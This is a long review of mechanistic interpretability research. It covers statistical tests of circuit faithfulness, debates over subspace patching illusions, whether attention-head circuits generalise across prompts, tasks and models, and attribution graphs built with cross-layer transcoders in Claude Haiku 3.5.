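A faithfulness score has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore wrote three strict requirements as statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's.
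- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to two circuits from compiled models and four that researchers had found in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
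| Docstring, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Number above 17, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Some of these failures are less damaging than they look. The equivalence test measures only how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, not by how much. A circuit that always falls short by 0.01 would fail, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the others would pass. Wang and colleagues had already reported that their circuit falls short on average.

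The minimality test is also stricter than Wang and colleagues' version, because it removes each connection while leaving the rest of the circuit intact. The model with two identical circuits would pass their version but fail this one, and a circuit that deliberately includes backup heads is likely to fail for the same reason. Even so, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the number circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

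A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no difference, but Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss a real one. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but that is weaker evidence than a measured bound on the remaining dependence would be.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier test. The Mary-and-John circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But when they replaced the removed parts' values with values from altered prompts, removing the Mary-and-John circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

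### Patching a single direction

The tests so far treat each head as a unit, although its output may carry several kinds of information. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction within a component's activations. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on prompts A and B, the patched activation is

$$a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even if the model never uses the direction. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is the third value plus twice the second, so it equals $x$. Only the third value carries the input to the output, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero.

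In a run with input 1, patching in the third value from a run with input 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ instead changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is again $2\times2+1=5$. This patch takes the difference between the two runs' first values, which doesn't affect the output, and adds part of it to the second value, which is normally constant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

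They found a similar case in GPT-2 small when they looked for the signal that determines which of the two name positions the Name Movers avoid. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer in the intended way. They applied it to the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the circuit, and to the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. Above 100%, the model tends to give the wrong name the higher logit.

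| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the next step is the Name Movers' queries. For the MLP layer, it is the output matrix, which reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. That leaves plenty of room for directions like the misleading one in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction, with a stronger effect than the original, after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random matrices.

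In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test in the second row would also reject good directions. In the toy network, they split the third hidden direction, $(0,0,1)$, into a part that does not affect the output, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a part that does, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

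This counterexample depends on scaling. If we stretch the second part to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again, but the same is true of the misleading direction. Without stretching, both directions fail the test, so it doesn't distinguish them in either case. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden axes swaps the directions' roles. Their argument therefore depends on GPT-2, where patching the whole MLP layer did not move the answer towards the wrong name at all.

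Wu and colleagues also report that patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They warn that a fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the answer stays the same. The effect in GPT-2 was larger. The logit difference fell 46.7% from about 3.5, which cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size matters because several components contribute to the answer, and three such shifts would reverse it.

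The two groups agree about where the signal is. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the intended name in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP layer. No single head in layer 8 was enough. When they left out one head at a time, heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, and both are S-Inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The groups still disagree mainly about the word "illusion", since Wu and colleagues regard directions like the one in the MLP layer as a normal part of how networks represent information.

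### Several circuits for one behaviour

Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence can single it out from its rivals. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the explanations of mechanistic interpretability are identifiable. The faithfulness test doesn't single out one circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The 26-head and 13-head circuits both pass, and versions with a fifth of the connections missing would pass too.

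Some of these alternatives exist because the model has several routes to the answer. A completeness test can in principle detect a missing route, since a circuit that omits one will behave differently from the model when another route is removed. In practice, researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the subsets of the circuit. Other alternatives exist because researchers define the task differently, and a completeness test can't choose between these because it uses the same ablation as the faithfulness test.

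Wang and colleagues' faithfulness result therefore supports only the claim that the 26 heads and the MLP layers produce most of the model's average preference for the right name when every other attention head gives its average output for similar sentences. It doesn't rule out other circuits or imply that the heads explain the model's answer to any particular sentence.

None of the three tests checks the descriptions of the heads either. The tests only keep or remove heads, so every score would be the same even if Wang and colleagues were wrong about what a Name Mover does. To test a description, a researcher has to replace the head with something that performs only the described function. Scherlis did this for an induction head in a two-layer model, and McDougall and colleagues did it for head 10.7. In both cases, the description left about a quarter of the measured effect unexplained.

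## Whether the circuits hold on other prompts and in other models

Wang and colleagues found and tested their circuit on one kind of sentence in one model. Their results don't show whether the same heads handle other prompts for the same task, what those heads do in other tasks, or whether other models work the same way.

### Prompts that should break the algorithm

Wang and colleagues' three-step procedure gives no answer when both names are repeated, yet GPT-2 small usually still predicts the correct name. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit in this case in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that each name occurs twice. In other prompts they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times. The table gives the average logit difference between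 "Mary" and "John" over 200 prompts of each kind.

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Repeating "Mary" makes the task harder for the full model but hardly affects the isolated circuit. When the name appears three times, the circuit's logit difference is more than twice the full model's, even though the proposed algorithm should fail completely.

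Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to replace every connection outside it with an average. The original sentences repeat only "John", so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". On the new prompts, the averaging therefore hides the repetition of "Mary", and the circuit can only steer away from "John". In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

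To find out how the full model handles these prompts, the researchers repeated the path patching. The same heads mattered as before, and no new ones had a substantial effect. The researchers added ten connections from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This made the circuit worse at the task, which brought it closer to the full model, as the last column shows. A third "Mary" required ten more connections. The circuit for three mentions has the original 26 heads and 130 connections instead of 110.

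This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the heads, but it doesn't fully explain the model's answers. The enlarged circuits recover only about 77% of the logit difference, and it is unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 favour the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain the choice. Nainani and colleagues also point to previous-token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first. But the model does better when "Mary" comes first, and by the usual account of the circuit, more attention to "Mary" at this stage should strengthen the signal against that name.

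These prompts differ from the originals by only a few words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found separately on variants of a task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject matter. It measures overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For the top 5% of connections, the average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.66, and some pairs of circuits failed on each other's prompts.

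Low overlap between circuits can come from the methods used to find them, even if the model works the same way. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two automatic methods applied to the same task found circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23, while a single method applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. The choice of method can affect the overlap more than the choice of task does.

### The same heads in another task

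Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the Mary-and-John circuit in a task about coloured objects. After one worked example, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does this badly, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium and first confirmed that it has all the parts of the original circuit. The negative head works differently in the larger model, where it attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which helps the model answer correctly.

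In the colour task, induction and duplicate-token heads connect the second "pencil" to the first. Heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers bring information about the question to the last token, and mover heads then copy a colour. Of the 32 heads that belong to either circuit, 25 belong to both. The main difference is that repetition directs the mover heads' attention towards certain words in the colour task and away from certain words in the Mary-and-John task.

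GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers used the correct answers to choose where the heads attended, so this gain is weaker evidence than the response of the mover heads. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contributions to the logits roughly tripled, as their role in the Mary-and-John circuit would predict.

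However, shared components don't always mean a shared procedure. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines circuits of heads and whole MLP layers in five models on six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and science questions. Within each task, recurring components made up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for any one prompt. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points.

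Much of the overlap came from MLP layers, which in the two Gemma 2 models made up over 90% of the circuits found by the first method. These layers may do general processing that every task needs. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt. Merullo and colleagues' comparison avoids some of these problems because it covers only attention heads and checks what they do in both tasks.

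### What heads do on ordinary text

A comparison of two tasks can still miss most of what a head does. Luger and colleagues therefore used HeadVis to see where heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 attend across a broad sample of text. The head that tracks line width also joins the pieces of long words and the two parts of years such as 1776. The head's queries, keys and outputs each form three clusters, one for each of these unrelated jobs, which suggests that the jobs are distinct inside the model too. Knowing a job still doesn't reveal its exact limits. When Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that wasn't apparent from its attention patterns or features.

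A second head was known for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained one. It also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it finds content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Different features mark the content in each setting, but the head's key matrix gives them similar keys. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, but they can't yet describe that job precisely enough to test on all text.

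The researchers only partly understood a third head. They tested it on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one does not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the misplaced city more than to any of the other four. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

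Luger and colleagues conclude that the role a head appears to play in a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across all text. "Rarely" is their impression from earlier work and a few case studies, and they did not measure how often the two differ.

### Longer training and larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion.

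The heads in the circuit kept changing during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to check whether the algorithm had changed too. They measured how much the answer depended on name movers and copy-suppression heads, how much those heads depended on S-Inhibition heads, and how much the S-Inhibition heads depended on heads that detect repetition. In models with at least 160 million parameters, all three measures stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer.

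Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger Pythia models, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. Copy suppression helps the Pythia models by lowering the logit of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small it lowers the logit of the right one. The Pythia models have similar architectures and the same training data, so the study can't show whether the algorithm would appear in another model family.

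A year earlier, it was uncertain whether the methods would work at all on a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model turns knowledge of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter A, B, C or D. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored near chance at giving the letter.

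Just 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues call some of these heads correct-letter heads because they attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Other heads, called content gatherers, direct this attention by bringing in information from the text of the right answer. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name "content gatherers" for similar heads in GPT-2 Medium.

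The researchers suspected that the correct-letter heads pick out the "Nth item in a list". With the usual letters, three dimensions of their queries and keys were enough for the heads to work. When the researchers relabelled the answers with random letters, patching in those three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the model did poorly and these heads did not seem to help. The methods could find important heads in a large model, but the description of those heads only partly held on other prompts.

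### The decomposition in three other models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) is the most direct test across model families. Xu used 500 Mary-and-John sentences and three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. All three models gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in at least 99.6% of sentences.

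Xu selected heads whose attention resembled that of the head classes in GPT-2 small and ablated each group. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

| Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five most like Name Movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five most like S-Inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

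A different group mattered most in each model. Ablating Pythia's previous-token heads left its accuracy unchanged when it had to complete a year with a later one, so their large effect isn't just general damage to the model. OLMo's result for Name Movers is less certain, because ablating random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with wide variation.

Xu concludes that there is no single circuit for this task across models of this size. The ablations show that the groups of heads differ in importance, but they are weaker evidence that the algorithms differ. Xu interprets Pythia's Name Movers as only reading an answer that earlier heads have already computed. But self-repair can hide the importance of such heads, as it did when Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. When Xu ablated Pythia's Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads together, the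 logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, which means the wrong name now had the higher logit.

This may also explain why Tigges and colleagues found the Name Movers important in Pythia models. Their path patching measured the heads' direct contribution, while Xu measured the effect after the rest of the model had adjusted. The choice of measure also matters in OLMoE, where ablating the S-Inhibition heads barely changed how often the right name came first but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

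Xu tested three further tasks and reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared both the same most important group of heads and a similar effect size. The second condition makes the results sound more varied than they are, since previous-token heads were the most important group in five of the twelve.

### Concentrated and spread-out circuits

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares how many heads a circuit depends on in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%.

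| Model | Ablations needed, Mary and John | Ablations needed, induction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

On factual questions, Pythia-1.4B needed 50 ablations and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed one. Venkatesh argues that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. That would be encouraging, because many large models share keys and values across attention heads.

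The counts may not be comparable, though. In these Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling one set affects all of them. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for names and for facts is in the first layer, where it may process input that every task needs. The control for the Mary-and-John task can't rule this out, because it was a random head from the middle of the network. In Xu's experiments, ablating five random first-layer heads in OLMo lowered its accuracy at continuing sequences such as days of the week by an average of 57.5 points.

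Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and method, so the study can't isolate the effect of the attention design. Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M. This conflicts with Tigges and colleagues' results and with Xu's earlier finding that a few induction heads were necessary for induction in every model tested, including Pythia-160M.

### Heads, head types and algorithms

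Specific heads carry over least well between models. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times, changing only the random seed. All six versions learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different heads. Researchers therefore need to search for the heads in each model separately, even when the design and training data are the same. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, a 2026 paper, trains a matrix to predict which components matter in one model from those that matter in another, rather than looking for exact matches.

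Head types carry over best to other models. Previous-token, induction and copying heads recur across model sizes and families, and content gatherers appear in both GPT-2 Medium and Chinchilla. But finding a familiar head type in a model doesn't show how much the model relies on it for a given task, as the results from the three billion-parameter models show.

The evidence for a shared algorithm covers fewer models. GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Medium and the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues traced all detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. Xu did not trace the connections between heads in OLMo or OLMoE, so those models may use the same steps with different weight on each, or a different method. When a prompt repeats both names, GPT-2 small still uses the same heads, but the rule "discard any repeated name" no longer describes what it does.

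## Attribution graphs, which trace features instead of heads

Attention-head circuits leave a lot unexplained. Most heads do several unrelated jobs, so finding an important head doesn't show which of its jobs matters on a given prompt. Researchers have also usually left the MLP layers in place without studying them, although GPT-2 small can't choose between Mary and John without those layers.

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. Neurons are smaller units than heads, but many of them also respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to express the first one's activations in terms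 of features.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used such features to build attribution graphs, each of which maps which features influenced which others, and ultimately the output, on one prompt.

### Replacing the MLP layers

Kissane and colleagues found features with sparse autoencoders, which describe the information in an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It can therefore replace the layer.

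Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

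JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, and a penalty on active features keeps their number small.

Models often repeat the same information in many layers, and a cross-layer feature can cover all the repetitions. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version needed only features in layer 1.

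The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised error is 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with transcoder features at once. The most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, but the researchers had excluded the easiest tokens, on which agreement would probably be higher.

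### Building a graph for one prompt

Because the replacement is this inaccurate, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and the predicted one, and add that difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also fix the attention weights and layer normalisation scales at their values from this run. The corrected model gives exactly the same logits as the original on this prompt, but only because the error nodes add back whatever the features miss.

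With all this fixed, features influence each other linearly. The influence of a source $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up its effects over every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The sum $h_t$ is the target's value before JumpReLU.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph has these invented influences:

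| Source | Influence on "Texas" | Influence on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 0.5 |
| "Texas" | | 2 |
| "say a capital" | | 1 |
| Error nodes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

"Dallas" supplies an eighth of the input to "say Austin" directly. It also supplies three quarters of the input to "Texas", which supplies half of the input to "say Austin". Its total influence is therefore $0.125 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The error nodes have an influence of 0.25 by the same calculation.

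Real graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They convert the influences into shares, ignoring their signs, and add up the shares along every path to the output. If $S$ is the matrix of shares, the total is

$$S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I-S)^{-1} - I .$$

They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten.

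The researchers then interpret the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with the same role on this prompt into a "supernode". For example, one prompt contained the word "Digital", which activated three features that respond to that word in different cases and contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so it mattered only that the word begins with D.

The last step is to test the graph by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero has too little effect. They hold attention fixed during these tests too, and they fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so direct effects up to that layer must match the graph. The informative results are the effects further along the path, especially on the model's answer.

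### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

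The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated "say Austin" features. The second route was a shortcut from Dallas that bypassed Texas.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features stayed about the same, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model output words that weren't capitals.

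They also replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression, because damage to the model could easily make it stop saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the right state. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, so those features may fit the mechanism less well.

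Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so they show that a mechanism exists on some prompts but not how common it is.

### Explaining where heads attend

Holding attention fixed leaves out the most interesting part of some computations. Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, but the graph shows only that features for "Sally" lead to the output "Sally", and not that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this omission can be seen as a step backward from the work on two-layer models.

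Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors $v_f$ with activations $a_f$. Leaving aside constants, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\;v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms} .$$

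Each term pairs a feature at the current position $i$ with one at position $j$. One hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and inspect the largest. Luger and colleagues used this kind of split to explain the rhyme-matching head.

The graph also has to show which heads carried each influence. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore find features at every layer and connect only those in adjacent layers. The part of the influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ that head $h$ carries is then

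$$a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right) A^{h} ,$$

where $A^h$ is the attention that the head gives to the position of $s$ from the position of $t$. The disadvantage is that influences through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret or hold only for the prompt in question.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method recovers both steps of induction. Heads at the first "Sally" attend to "Aunt" mainly because a feature for first names matches a feature for titles that precede names. These heads write to the residual stream at "Sally" that it is the name of an aunt. At the final "Aunt", other heads match both names in general and names of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

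To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of the relevant heads' attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. To get this effect, the researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that self-repair had been compensating for part of the intervention.

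The two steps are the same as in Elhage and colleagues' small models, but here the match depends on broad categories, such as names and titles, as well as on identical tokens. Kamath and colleagues did not examine how position affects these scores. Position probably matters, because a text can mention several people with titles.

The method also revealed heads that check whether two things match. When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two agree, and another set does so if they disagree. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question.

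These attributions explain the score at one position, but attention weights also depend on the scores at all other positions. The researchers can inspect those scores too, but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

### Errors and substitute mechanisms

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path can't be traced past one. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Kamath and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. They found that heads select the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

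A transcoder can also predict an MLP layer's output accurately while computing it differently. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other through successive layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't. If the original model works the way the per-layer graph shows, the simpler cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though its features are easier to follow.

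Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short paths than for long ones.

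*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, also objects that transcoders can break up a geometric structure that the original model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show many separate features, each responding to a combination such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Both descriptions can predict the right sums, but the list of combinations doesn't show what the combinations have in common.

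The joint review also points out that a graph covers only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because features are often very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, although these can matter. Claude Haiku 3.5 has features that make it decline to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

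Ameisen and colleagues accept most of these limits and treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. This is a reasonable defence of the Dallas result, where the intervention changed the answer as predicted. The defence is weaker for a graph dominated by error nodes, because it provides no hypothesis to test.

### Whether plain neurons would do

Some of these problems come from using a substitute for the MLP layers, so researchers have also gone back to the model's own neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argues that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field has assumed.

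For each forward pass, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then examined what drove each neuron's strong activations and how later neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. This suggests that a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated texts may still have a single role.

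The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using such a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, though the test used random text for comparison, which is easier than telling apart closely related passages. After the researchers ablated a neuron, having the language model simulate its strong activations from the description undid 73% of the reversible damage.

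Other comparisons favour transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on reconstruction and interpretability at the same sparsity, although they expected graphs of neurons to be useful too. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort nodes into meaningful groups, using graphs for 100 questions like the Dallas one. The model placed 60.2% of transcoder features in a group but only 21.6% of neurons.

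That gap comes partly from the number of nodes in each graph. The neuron graphs had about 148 nodes on average and the transcoder graphs about 45, so the neuron graphs probably included more nodes of little importance. The number of grouped nodes was similar, at 32 neurons and 27 features. Still, the neuron graph for a question about Burlington had no group for Vermont, the necessary intermediate step, while the transcoder graph did. The studies also used different models and different ways of describing neurons, so the results don't settle whether neurons or transcoder features are the better unit.

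### Cost and automatic labelling

Training the transcoders takes a lot of computation, but it has to happen only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a common AI processor. They estimate about 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version, using more features and more training data.

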